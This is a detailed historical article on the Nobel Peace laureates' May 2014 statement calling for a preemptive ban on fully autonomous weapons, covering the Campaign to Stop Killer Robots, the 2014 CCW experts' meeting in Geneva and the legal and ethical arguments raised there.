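# The Nobel Peace Laureates' 2014 Call for a Preemptive Ban on Killer Robots

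## How the campaign for a ban began, 2012 to early 2014

On 12 May 2014, 14 individuals and six organizations that had won the Nobel Peace Prize called for a treaty ban on "killer robots", weapons that would select and attack targets on their own. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014), a coalition of non-governmental organizations (NGOs), publicized their joint statement the day before governments opened their first multilateral meeting on such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. The American activist Jody Williams, one of the signatories, had helped start the coalition in 2012.

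### What a killer robot is

Campaigners use the terms "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots", while diplomats use "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). Christof Heyns, a law professor who was then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, set out the definition that most people in the debate accept. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) defines these weapons as robotic weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch, the New York-based rights group, had endorsed that wording.

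An armed drone is not a killer robot, because a person at a control station decides whom to attack and when to fire. Williams found that people thought of drones as soon as she mentioned killer robots. In Democracy Now!'s *Killer Robots* (2012), an interview from the campaign's first weeks, her husband Steve Goose, who directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch, explained why the group treated the two separately. It had criticized the Obama administration's drone strikes at length because of how the government used drones, but it objected to killer robots themselves.

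A supervised weapon, which attacks on its own while a person watches and can override it, falls between a drone and a killer robot. Heyns doubted that the override would mean much in practice, because the machine might make decisions in nanoseconds, using information the supervisor could not see. In that case, he considered the weapon fully autonomous, even if it was officially described as supervised.

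Automatic defences are harder to separate from autonomous weapons. Phalanx, a gun system on US Navy ships, detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles and aircraft without waiting for an order, so the definition, read literally, fits it. Heyns distinguished automatic machines, which work in structured and predictable surroundings, from autonomous ones, which work in open and changing surroundings and may therefore act unpredictably. He listed Phalanx among existing weapons with some degree of autonomy, but wrote that nobody had yet deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy. Global News' *Nobel Peace Prize laureates add support to ban on ‘killer robots’*, a news story on the laureates' statement, lists Phalanx among the autonomous weapons that countries already use.

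Campaign members later told the journalist Topol (2016), in *How To Save Mankind From A New Breed Of Killer Robots*, that they objected to offensive systems, partly because those might target people, but not to defensive ones. This distinction does not settle every case. Israel's Harpy flies into an area, hunts for enemy radar and crashes into it, and Topol considered it a fully autonomous offensive weapon already in service. The Campaign called such weapons "precursors". Topol reported that the vagueness was deliberate, because countries such as the United States would not have joined a conversation about weapons they already owned. A preemptive ban is a treaty prohibition that states adopt before anyone uses the weapon, so the campaigners could describe theirs that way only by setting existing systems aside.

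### The earlier bans

The campaigners took their method from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, whose members documented the harm in the field and then worked with sympathetic governments on a treaty. Williams was its founding coordinator. A handful of NGOs that worked in mined countries began organizing for a global ban in late 1991 and early 1992, and their coalition grew to more than 1,200 organizations in 80 countries, according to the Nobel Prize website's *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*.

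The obvious place for that treaty was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), through which governments restrict weapons they consider needlessly cruel or indiscriminate toward civilians. But the CCW's members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a measure. When they failed to agree on a ban on mines, Canada invited willing countries to sign a separate treaty, the Mine Ban Treaty, in Ottawa in December 1997. CCW talks also failed on cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Supporters moved the process to Oslo, and a treaty followed in 2008.

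Leaving the CCW meant that some major military powers stayed out. By Topol's count in 2016, 162 states had joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel had not. Williams and her colleagues conceded that neither treaty had eradicated the weapon it banned, but they argued that both had sharply reduced the weapons' use and made them disreputable, including among countries that never signed.

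The earlier campaigns, including the one against landmines, had drawn attention to the weapons' victims. They built a pyramid of shoes outside the UN in Geneva and put up a giant sculpture of a chair with a broken leg, which still stands there. Campaigners against killer robots could not use this method because nobody had fielded the weapons and there were no casualties to point to. Topol saw this as one of their main difficulties. When the coalition launched, however, Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada said the lesson of landmines was not to wait for a global crisis before acting.

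They looked to blinding lasers as a precedent for a preemptive ban. In 1995, before armies had begun using such weapons, the CCW's members adopted Protocol IV, which prohibited lasers designed to blind people. Human Rights Watch had led the NGO effort behind the protocol, and Goose had worked on it. The precedent addressed two doubts by showing that states would sometimes give up a weapon in advance and that they had once done so by consensus within the CCW, with the major military powers taking part.

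Protocol IV is a good precedent for the timing of a ban on killer robots, but it is a weak guide to drafting one because a blinding laser is a fairly distinct device with one purpose. Heyns observed that autonomous weapons combine many technologies, most of which have civilian uses, and develop in small steps, so clear lines are hard to draw. Some of the experts he cited thought that rules should address how people use such systems, and with what intent, rather than the hardware.

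### How the coalition formed

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, began to write and speak against military robots before the coalition existed, after he came across American plans for them in 2007. In 2009 he and other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Governments paid little attention. "We could not have the international discussion going at all," he told Topol.

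Williams came to the subject in 2010 while researching extrajudicial killings, when she read experts who compared the drone to the Ford Model T, an early and crude version of what was coming. By Topol's account, she found Goose in the kitchen and they began to talk about a new coalition. In April 2011 Williams called for a ban in an article for the *International Journal of Intelligence Ethics*. Goose's colleague Mary Wareham started to sound out other groups and went to Sheffield to see Sharkey. Williams, Goose and Wareham had worked together before. Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham* records that Wareham was Williams's assistant on the landmine campaign in 1996 and 1997.

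Several small organizations had separately become concerned about killer robots before Williams, Goose and Wareham brought their campaigning experience and contacts to the issue. The Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi published a report on drones and robots in May 2011, and the British group Article 36 called for a ban in March 2012.

Representatives of seven NGOs established the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012, according to its launch announcement (2013). The coalition was still taking shape a month later, when Williams told Democracy Now! that she and others were "already working to bring together organizations to create a steering committee". She said they envisioned a campaign very similar to the one against landmines, with national and international strategies and partner governments.

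Williams's own organization, the Nobel Women's Initiative, was one of the Campaign's founders. Williams and five other women who had won the peace prize set up the Initiative in January 2006. Based in Ottawa, it uses the prestige of the prize to draw attention to women working for peace, justice and equality. The Campaign's launch announcement did not list the seven founding groups, but its *Nobel laureates call for killer robots ban* (2014) described the Initiative as a co-founder, and the Initiative sat on the nine-member steering committee from the start. Human Rights Watch supplied the coordinator, Wareham, and much of the research. The Initiative could add Williams as a public face and direct contact with other laureates.

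### The case in public

Human Rights Watch (2012) opened the public argument on 19 November 2012 with *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Part of the case rested on international humanitarian law, the laws of war. A soldier must tell combatants from civilians (distinction) and must not attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality). Both duties require judgment about people and circumstances, and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch doubted that anyone could program it in advance. *Losing Humanity* also argued that robots lack human qualities, such as compassion, that can restrain killing even where the law permits it, and that the law would lose much of its power to deter if no one could be held to account for what a machine did.

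A counterargument to the ban was available from the first week. In a clip that Democracy Now! played to Williams, Tom Standage of *The Economist* said that a robot soldier would not rape, burn villages or lose its temper, so one might prefer to leave such decisions to machines. Williams answered that soldiers sometimes spare people for reasons a machine would not register. She also argued that a country whose soldiers no longer risk death will find it easier to go to war, an objection that better software would not address.

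On 21 November, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its first policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it forbids developing or fielding fully autonomous weapons unless officials follow set approval procedures. Heyns praised it as a form of moratorium. It did not ban these weapons outright, and the department did not define "appropriate".

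The Campaign went public in London on 23 April 2013, a day after 60 representatives of 33 NGOs met there to plan. It demanded a comprehensive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, through an international treaty and national laws. Campaigners took a friendly robot to Parliament Square to hand out stickers. Many people laughed, and Topol admitted she was one of them. Wareham remembered an early *New York Times* story that placed her between the Tea Party and the antiwar group Code Pink.

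### From the Human Rights Council to the CCW

Heyns's report, dated 9 April 2013, went before the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May. This was the first time states had discussed autonomous weapons in an international forum, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. Heyns asked each state to halt the testing, production, transfer and use of such weapons until governments had agreed on an international framework, which was less than the Campaign wanted. He also proposed a panel of experts that would report within a year.

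He was cautious because, from the evidence, he thought it likely that autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war in some settings, such as a traditional battlefield where the machine only returns fire, but would fail in others, such as where they had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. For him, though, the overriding question was whether it is inherently wrong for a machine to decide to kill a human being, even an enemy soldier. If it is, no level of technical performance can justify it.

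Heyns also gave the best argument for acting early. People know too little about a technology's risks to write good rules before it exists, but once it exists, its availability and vested interests may defeat any attempt to control it. He concluded that governments might never have a better time to act. This reasoning supports a pause at least as well as a permanent ban, and Heyns recommended a pause.

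Twenty countries responded in the debate. Wareham (2014), the Campaign's coordinator, recorded in *Report on Activities* that several of them, including Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, wanted the CCW to take up the subject. In October, sixteen countries backed the idea at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, the French ambassador who was about to chair the CCW's annual meeting, signalled that he would propose a mandate. This put the question before the states most likely to build the weapons and gave each of them a veto.

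On 15 November 2013, the CCW's members adopted the mandate by consensus. A single objection would have blocked it, and Sharkey remembered the decision as "nail-biting". Topol described it as a vote, but the CCW's members do not vote. Under the mandate, the chairperson would hold an "informal Meeting of Experts" from 13 to 16 May 2014, where governments could discuss new technologies related to lethal autonomous weapons systems. He would then report "under his own responsibility" to the next annual meeting.

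That wording allowed the experts' meeting to discuss the issue, but not to negotiate a treaty or adopt a ban. The report would be the chair's own, so governments did not have to agree on its contents and would not be bound by it. Only the annual meeting in November 2014 could decide whether to continue the talks or move them to a Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW's more formal stage. Even then, negotiating a treaty would require a later decision, again by consensus.

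Williams credited the mandate to seven months of pressure by the Campaign, and wrote that UN officials and governments also gave the Campaign credit. She and Wareham both wrote as insiders. The speed does suggest that the pressure had some effect, since 44 states spoke publicly on the subject for the first time during 2013, by Wareham's count. But Heyns had finished his report two weeks before the London launch, and his predecessor had asked for an expert group on robotic weapons in 2010. France's willingness to sponsor a mandate in a meeting that its own ambassador chaired must have helped too.

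The US Naval War College and the London think tank Chatham House held workshops in February 2014, and in March two Campaign representatives briefed the UN Secretary-General's disarmament advisers. Later that month the International Committee of the Red Cross brought 21 governments together in Geneva. The laureates issued their first statement as a group on 12 May, six months after governments had settled the dates, subject and limits of their own Geneva meeting. In their opening lines, which appear in Afri's *Nobel Peace Laureates Call for Preemptive Ban on Autonomous Weapons*, the laureates credited the Campaign with helping to "spur governments to begin discussions".

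## The statement of 12 May 2014 and its signatories

Jody Williams gathered the signatures herself. She had 20 before the release date, according to *First UN meeting on killer robots*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' online guide to the Geneva talks. She released the statement at a press briefing in the UN building in Geneva on the morning of Monday 12 May. The Campaign had also scheduled Steve Goose to present *Shaking the Foundations*, a new Human Rights Watch report on killer robots and human rights law. Wareham recorded that 20 UN correspondents attended. The Nobel Women's Initiative issued its own press release from Ottawa the same day.

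Neither organization named an author. Williams probably wrote at least part of the text, because it contains the comparison that had struck her in 2010: the laureates predicted that new systems would one day "make drones seem as quaint as the Model T Ford does today".

### The arguments

The statement runs to ten paragraphs. After crediting the Campaign, the laureates called it "unconscionable that human beings are expanding research and development of lethal machines" that could kill people without human intervention, but they gave no reasons for this moral judgment. Human Rights Watch had given one in *Shaking the Foundations*. As Common Dreams (2014), a progressive American news site, reported that day, it argued that a machine cannot understand or respect the value of life, so giving it the power to take a life would undermine human dignity. The laureates left this argument out, so their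 statement offered no moral argument to readers who did not already share their intuition. This is a real weakness, because Heyns had treated the moral question as the overriding one.

The laureates took their legal argument from *Losing Humanity*, the 2012 Human Rights Watch report. They repeated its warning that such robots would face "serious challenges" in meeting the rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity, which limits force to what a legitimate military aim requires. This objection would no longer apply if engineers overcame those challenges, so it supports a ban only while machines perform badly. The laureates also cited Heyns in support, but did not mention that he thought autonomous weapons might comply with the law in some settings, or that he had recommended a pause rather than a ban.

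The laureates devoted one paragraph to the arguments for the weapons. According to them, supporters note that robots do not put soldiers' lives at risk, do not tire and do not become frightened, and that emotion would not cloud a robot's decisions. Supporters also say robots would end up cheaper than crewed systems, which appeals to governments that are cutting their budgets.

The laureates replied that a robot would have no compassion, which can stop a soldier from killing civilians. But it would also lack the fear and anger that can lead soldiers to kill civilians. Whether civilians would be safer depends on how often each emotion determines what soldiers do, and the laureates offered no evidence about that. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued the opposite of the laureates' case in Geneva that week.

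The laureates accepted that the weapons could save soldiers' lives, but wrote that many people feared leaving the killing to machines might make it easier to go to war and "shift the burden of armed conflict onto civilians". Williams had made the argument about easier wars in 2012. The burden would shift because, if machines replace soldiers, civilians will make up more of the dead. This is the best reply in the statement, because it presents the main attraction of the weapons as a danger. But the argument also applies to drones and missiles, whose crews already fight from a safe distance, and the Campaign was not trying to ban those weapons.

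The laureates did not answer the points about fatigue and cost. They could have used the point about cost in their case for a ban, since cheap weapons spread faster, but they did not.

The laureates then asked whether the military commander, the robot's manufacturer or the software company should answer for an unlawful killing. They called the obstacles to accountability "huge" and warned that the law would lose much of its power to deter. They did not explain why a commander who deploys such a robot should escape blame, and they did not mention the state that uses it. A new Human Rights Watch report went further, finding both criminal and civil law "ill suited to the task", according to Common Dreams.

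Finally, the laureates argued that lethal robots would change war permanently and "likely spawn a new arms race". They did not describe how the race would start, but had said earlier that governments and companies were spending billions of dollars on research into new systems for air, land and sea.

The laureates' argument about an arms race makes the clearest case for an international agreement. A government worried about compassion or the laws of war can decide on its own not to build the weapons, but one worried about an arms race needs its rivals to hold back too. *Time for international action on killer robots* (2014), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' press release of 12 May, quotes only this passage from the statement, so the Campaign evidently liked it.

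### The forecast and the drone count

The laureates wrote that some experts expected fully autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years and that others thought they could come sooner. They did not name any of these experts. The laureates meant the forecast to convey urgency, but a diplomat could also take a date two or three decades away as a reason not to hurry.

The laureates also wrote that over 70 countries already had drones and that many wanted to make them more autonomous. They gave no source for the figure and did not distinguish armed drones from unarmed ones. The figure therefore indicates how widely drones had spread, but not how many countries were close to having a killer robot.

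The laureates also warned that some machines were "already taking the place of soldiers on the battlefield", without saying which. The Nobel Women's Initiative was more careful in its accompanying press release, *Nobel Peace Laureates Call For Preemptive Ban on "Killer Robots"* (2014). It acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but said that the United States, China, Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United Kingdom were using robotic systems with various degrees of autonomy and lethality.

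### What the statement leaves out

The laureates embraced the Campaign's "goal of a preemptive ban", but their statement did not use the word "treaty" or specify who should adopt the ban, in what forum or by when. They also asked nothing of the diplomats arriving in Geneva. The Campaign was much more definite in its release of the same day, calling on governments to commit to drafting new international law and demanding a treaty, as it had at its launch.

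The laureates wrote only about war. In its remarks to the Geneva meeting on 13 May, one of the signatories, Amnesty International (2014), asked for a prohibition that would also cover police use and "less lethal" robotic weapons, arguing that these can kill too.

The statement also does not precisely define "fully autonomous". The laureates described weapons "able to select and attack targets on their own". This description is close to Heyns's definition and raises the same problem for weapons already in service, such as Phalanx and Harpy. The laureates did not discuss supervised weapons.

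A month later, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots summarized the statement as a call to ban weapons that select and attack targets "without meaningful human control". The statement does not use that phrase, which is part of a standard promoted by Article 36 that requires people to control individual decisions to target and attack. This is a different test from the one in the statement, and the difference matters for supervised weapons, because a government could argue that they are under meaningful control if the person watching has enough time and information to step in.

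The laureates also did not propose a way for countries to check that others are keeping to a ban. Their description of drones shows why this would be hard. They wrote that a drone can fly thousands of miles by itself but still needs people at computer screens to fire its weapons. If software took over the firing, the aircraft could look exactly the same, and an inspector could not tell a permitted drone from a prohibited one from the outside.

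A joint appeal need not be as detailed as a draft treaty, and the gaps probably made this one easier to sign. Former presidents, Quakers and doctors could agree that machines should not choose whom to kill, even if they did not agree on what a treaty should say about ship defences.

### The signatories

The table below follows the list in the Initiative's release, except that it corrects the year of Amnesty International's prize from 1978 to 1977 and the spelling of Jayantha Dhanapala's first name.

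| Signatory | Prize year | Background in May 2014, or person who signed for the organization |
|---|---|---|
| Mairead Maguire | 1976 | Northern Irish peace activist; Nobel Women's Initiative |
| Adolfo Pérez Esquivel | 1980 | Argentine human rights activist |
| Lech Wałęsa | 1983 | Former president of Poland |
| Desmond Tutu | 1984 | South African archbishop |
| Óscar Arias Sánchez | 1987 | Former president of Costa Rica |
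| Rigoberta Menchú Tum | 1992 | Guatemalan Indigenous rights activist; Nobel Women's Initiative |
| F.W. de Klerk | 1993 | Former president of South Africa |
| José Ramos-Horta | 1996 | Former president of Timor-Leste |
| Jody Williams | 1997 | American activist; chair of the Nobel Women's Initiative |
| John Hume | 1998 | Northern Irish politician |
| Shirin Ebadi | 2003 | Iranian lawyer; Nobel Women's Initiative |
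| Muhammad Yunus | 2006 | Bangladeshi economist |
| Leymah Gbowee | 2011 | Liberian peace activist; Nobel Women's Initiative |
| Tawakkol Karman | 2011 | Yemeni journalist; Nobel Women's Initiative |
| American Friends Service Committee (the Quakers) | 1947 | General secretary Shan Cretin |
| Amnesty International | 1977 | Secretary-general Salil Shetty |
| International Campaign to Ban Landmines | 1997 | Executive director Sylvie Brigot-Vilain |
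| International Peace Bureau | 1910 | Secretary-general Colin Archer |
| International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War | 1985 | Executive director Michael Christ |
| Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs | 1995 | President Jayantha Dhanapala |

The 14 individual signatories were eight men and six women. All six women belonged to the Nobel Women's Initiative, which had helped to found the Campaign.

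At least two of the organizations were also members of the Campaign. Pugwash, an international network of scientists and scholars that works on arms control, sat on the steering committee. Its president, Dhanapala, a former head of disarmament at the UN, was part of the Campaign's team in Geneva. Amnesty International told the meeting on 13 May that it was a member. Amnesty International UK's *States take first step towards curbing the threat of killer robots*, a press release on the November 2013 decision to hold the talks, already lists it among the Campaign's British members, so it had joined months before the statement.

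Eight of the 20 signatures came from people or organizations that belonged to the coalition they were endorsing. The Campaign did not hide this, and its press release identified Jody Williams as both a signatory and a spokesperson. But the statement brought less outside support than the number of signatures suggests.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), which signed the statement, is a borderline case. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Delegation of Campaign Members* (2014), which the coalition gave the UN before the meeting, lists the 12 member organizations that sent people. It includes an Austrian group called ICBL-CMC Austria, but not the international ICBL. The American Friends Service Committee, the International Peace Bureau and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War are also absent. The Campaign had 51 members at the time, so any of them might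 have belonged without sending anyone to Geneva.

The four former presidents are better evidence that the idea had spread beyond the people who worked on it. Three had led countries with armed forces, and the fourth had led Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948. None had governed any of the six countries that the Initiative named as users of increasingly autonomous systems. Three signatories came from those countries, Jody Williams from the United States and Maguire and Hume from the United Kingdom, but none of them had led a national government.

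Several well-known laureates are not on the list. Barack Obama, who won in 2009, was then commander-in-chief of the US armed forces, whose 2012 directive allowed fully autonomous weapons if officials approved them. Jimmy Carter (2002), Mikhail Gorbachev (1990) and Shimon Peres (1994), who was then president of Israel, are also absent. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has won the prize three times and had held its own meeting on autonomous weapons that March, is not listed either. Their absence is not evidence that they refused, because Jody Williams may not have asked them. Neither the Initiative nor the Campaign said in its releases which laureates she had approached.

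### Twenty signatories or twenty-one

The statement had 20 signatories on the day of its release, including organizations. Human Rights Watch (2014) wrote four days later that "20 Nobel Peace laureates" had issued it, which a reader could easily take to mean 20 people. The signatories represented 18 prizes, because Jody Williams shared hers with the landmine campaign, and Gbowee and Karman were joint winners in 2011.

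In June 2014 the Campaign began to refer to "more than 20" laureates and included Betty Williams, who had shared the 1976 prize with Maguire. Her name is not in the Initiative's release or in Afri's reprint. She most likely added it after 12 May, which would bring the total to 21. Firstpost's 2016 interview *'Machines can't make life & death decisions'* is consistent with this, since it credits the call to Jody Williams "along with 20 of her fellow" laureates. The Nobel Women's Initiative's profile of its chair, *Meet Jody Williams, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, also gives the number as "more than 20".

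The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots never settled on one figure for the number of signatories. Its *Statement to the CCW annual meeting, 13-14 November* (2014) gave 20 again, and its review of the year returned to "more than 20". Common Dreams printed only 19 names because its list lacks Pugwash, probably through a copying error, since the Campaign already counted six organizations in its release that day.

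### The first press coverage

Common Dreams led with the laureates on 12 May and printed the whole statement. Canada's Global News also focused a story on them. It quoted two passages from the statement, both among those the Nobel Women's Initiative had highlighted in its release.

The larger news organizations were more interested in the UN meeting and in Human Rights Watch. Wareham's selection of press coverage has 11 items dated 12 May, from outlets including *The Washington Post*, CBS and NBC, and none of the headlines mentions a Nobel laureate. CBS attributed the warning to "activists", and Al Jazeera America to "human rights groups". *PC World* and the *International Business Times* ran headlines about robots in policing, which Human Rights Watch had covered in its report but the laureates had not mentioned. Reporters may well have quoted the laureates further down, but the Campaign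 had given reporters a prominent statement and a new report on the same morning, the day before a UN meeting that was itself news.

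## The statement at the Geneva meeting, May to November 2014

Governments met on 13 May at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, with Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France as chair. Thirty countries gave opening statements, then nine NGOs spoke, including the Nobel Women's Initiative. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that Jody Williams delivered the laureates' statement in her remarks. According to the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate*, the Initiative submitted it as an open letter, which it may well have done in addition to her remarks.

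Michael Møller, the acting head of the UN's Geneva office, had already welcomed the campaigners warmly in his opening remarks, *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (Møller, 2014). He said it would be "remiss" not to acknowledge their work, and singled out the leadership of Williams and of Jayantha Dhanapala, who had signed the statement for Pugwash. He urged delegates to take "bold action" and called the protocol on blinding lasers "an example to be followed again". He did not mention the laureates' statement, and as a UN official he had no part in the governments' decision.

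The Campaign brought 40 people, half of them women. It held a side event every day, and each drew more than 100 delegates, by Wareham's count. Williams and Dhanapala sat on the last panel, "The Way Forward", with Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, according to Pugwash's *Geneva killer robot side event*. The effect of one document is hard to isolate amid so much lobbying. Fourteen of the 26 countries that spoke on the final day acknowledged the role of civil society. Wareham summarized the governments' speeches and had every reason to note a reference to the laureates' statement, but recorded none.

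### Arkin, Sharkey and Williams

Late on the first afternoon, two roboticists who had argued with each other for years debated the case for the weapons. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology called human beings "the weakest point in the kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. He considered a ban premature because he thought that robots, "if properly developed and deployed", could behave more ethically than soldiers and so save civilian lives.

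Noel Sharkey replied that decades of research and funding had produced no reliable method for telling civilians from combatants. He considered proportionality harder still, because it takes an experienced commander's judgment and no formula exists for weighing a military advantage against civilian deaths. He also attacked Arkin's assumption that one country would use the weapons in limited circumstances. He expected them to spread widely, and said nobody could know what would happen when rival machines met.

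The delegates were silent when the chair invited questions. Then Williams asked Arkin when the "military industrial complex" had ever created a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. She added that robots might be inevitable, but handing them decisions about life and death was not.

Her question was about motives, but a weapon could kill fewer civilians even if engineers built it for another reason. The US delegation said the next day that autonomy in existing systems could make them more accurate. But Arkin's promise depended on armies developing and using the robots properly, and it was fair to ask whether they would, since an army that wants speed might not invest in restraint.

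Arkin was closer to the campaigners on policy than his argument suggests. He said that nobody should deploy weapons that could not comply with the laws of war, and he supported a moratorium until governments had agreed on definitions and established whether the humanitarian benefits were achievable. But he would have allowed the machines if they became good enough, whereas the laureates wanted a ban regardless. If the machines did become good enough, Sharkey's point about distinction would not support a ban, though his warning about rival machines might.

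On Wednesday morning Peter Asaro, a philosopher and Sharkey's vice-chair at the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, gave the moral reasoning that the laureates had left out. He argued that the laws of war depend on recognizing that the people one is about to kill are human, and that a machine cannot do this or consider the value of a life.

Canada's delegate was sceptical, suggesting that the "ugh factor" may differ between societies and could fade as people get used to civilian robots. Germany agreed that new technologies change what people find acceptable, but saw this as a reason for caution. It did not want its society to get used to machines making life-and-death decisions before anyone had thought through the ethics. Canada's point somewhat weakens an appeal based on intuition alone, but it has less force against Asaro's argument, whose merit doesn't depend on how comfortable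 people are with the weapons.

### Whether existing law is enough

Three lawyers opened the legal session on Wednesday afternoon, and none of them favoured a ban. Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy said that autonomous weapons were not inherently illegal and that existing law was "adequate" to regulate them. Matthew Waxman of Columbia University, a former official in the George W. Bush administration, called a ban "not only unnecessary, but inappropriate". He thought a ban might even do moral harm, if the weapons would have made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Marco Sassòli of the University of Geneva assumed that computers would one day be able to tell civilians from combatants. He said that only human beings can be inhumane, and pointed out that computers would not commit rape.

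Melzer and Waxman wanted states to improve their legal reviews of new weapons rather than adopt a ban. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from which the British campaign group takes its name, requires each state to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Melzer proposed that governments write joint guidance for these reviews and look for consensus on ethical limits. Waxman wanted them to share their best practices.

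Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch objected that the organizers had left out lawyers with other views. She said the weapons' inability to comply with existing law was a major problem and that new law was the best solution. Heather Roff, speaking for Sharkey's committee, answered the point about rape by saying that it is often state policy, so taking soldiers out of the fighting would not necessarily prevent it.

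On the first day, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had reported in *Autonomous weapons* (2014) on its own expert meeting in March, where participants had disagreed about whether existing law was adequate. It now said the panel's case rested on "many assumptions and unknowns". It asked the lawyers whether "not inherently illegal" meant only that the weapons would not be illegal in every circumstance, and how anyone could test a weapon whose effects were hard to predict.

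The ICRC's first question matters because the lawyers had made two separate claims. Their claim that the weapons are not inherently illegal is compatible with a ban, because nobody would need a treaty if existing law already prohibited them in all circumstances. Their claim that existing law is adequate is the real argument against a ban, and it relies on the reviews. Pakistan objected that each state reviews its own weapons, while the problem needed a multilateral solution. Belarus remarked that if existing law were always enough, governments might as well disband the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's main negotiating body for arms control.

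Governments disagreed about the technology as well. Sweden thought the laws of war effectively ruled out autonomous weapons for the time being. The British delegate said the technology "is not there and may never be". Israel called it "unfounded" to claim that machines could never reach certain capabilities, and argued that commanders could make the task easier by limiting a weapon to particular targets or territory. Israel wanted states to judge each system case by case, which a general ban would prevent.

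On Thursday the experts discussed the laureates' question of who should answer for an unlawful killing. Thilo Marauhn of the University of Giessen said that the decisive moment was the launch of the attack, and that neither the programmer nor the commander would escape the law. Sharkey's committee replied that the machine makes the final decision after launch. Human Rights Watch still had "serious doubts" that anyone could be meaningfully held to account. Boulanin and Grip's *Humanitarian arms control*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), noted that Sweden considered the states themselves responsible, however many people and machines contributed to the decision. State responsibility would let victims' governments pursue the responsible state, but would not put any individual on trial.

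The laureates' warning that robots would make it easier to go to war had more support from governments. Japan, India, Pakistan and the Holy See raised it. Melzer answered that any weapon can lower the attacker's risk and that states already have a legal duty to settle their disputes peacefully. That is true, but it is a weak answer because states have often broken this duty.

A French officer, Lieutenant Colonel Olivier Madiot, questioned whether armies would want the weapons. He said nobody was planning to deploy them. He also replied to the claim about cost that the laureates had left unanswered, saying he expected the weapons to be expensive to buy and maintain.

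### The Martens Clause

Delegates repeatedly referred to the Martens Clause, a passage in the laws of war named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899. In cases that no treaty covers, the clause keeps people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of the public conscience". If public conscience can make a weapon unlawful, a moral appeal by well-known people could count as legal evidence, at least of what the public thinks.

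The United States rejected this, arguing that the clause only restates that customary law applies where there is no specific rule, and that nothing in customary law prohibits autonomy in weapons. The American delegate added that if public opinion could make a weapon unlawful, the law would change every time opinion did, and that "new weapons are often publicly denounced". Waxman also denied that the clause imposed any extra requirements. Melzer thought public conscience was a valid ethical consideration but not a binding one.

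Christof Heyns, who spoke in a personal capacity, thought autonomous weapons were the "exact kind of situation" for which the Martens Clause existed. The ICRC recalled that the International Court of Justice had found the clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in technology. Brazil called it a "keystone" of the laws of war. India considered it important but doubted that it would be enough, since public conscience and the media might not react in time to prevent casualties.

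The American objection is sound but limited. Twenty signatures are a poor measure of the public conscience, and soldiers need to know what the law is before they fight. But the laureates had not claimed that the weapons were already illegal. They wanted a new ban, which governments can adopt for moral reasons whatever the Martens Clause means. Under the American reading, the laureates could still try to persuade governments, though their disapproval had no legal force until states wrote it into a treaty. The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so the United States was one of the states they had to persuade.

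*Nations confront killer robots challenge* (2014), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' first account of the week, discusses the clause and then cites the heavy press and social media coverage as a sign of "widespread public interest". Interest is much weaker evidence than the clause would require, since people can follow a story about killer robots without having decided they want a ban.

### The all-male panels

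Williams also complained in Geneva that all 18 experts who introduced the sessions were men. Norway's delegation raised this too. Reaching Critical Will's *December 2014 E-News* (2014), a newsletter from the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, put the number at 17. It probably left out Youngwoon Park, a South Korean official who appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts* but not on the provisional agenda (CCW, 2014), which names 17 men.

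In an essay for *Foreign Policy* on 11 June, Williams wrote that someone had quietly told several men in the Campaign that "there were no suitable women to fill the slots". This excuse was hard to take seriously, because the Campaign's own delegation included women who worked on the law and ethics of these weapons, such as Docherty and Roff. Officials had also suggested that the campaigners should be pleased that at least one woman was moderating a panel. In fact two women were, the ambassadors of Mali and Sierra Leone, who each chaired a legal session.

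Women from the Campaign met on 14 May to plan a response. Article 36 then opened a list of men who pledged not to speak on all-male panels about peace and security, and more than three dozen signed within days. At the next meeting, in April 2015, ten of the 30 presenters were women, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015). Norway's protest probably helped, and Croatia raised the issue again in November. Even so, the inclusion of women presenters is the clearest case of governments making a change that Williams had requested in Geneva, and it had nothing to do with the laureates' statement.

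### What governments supported

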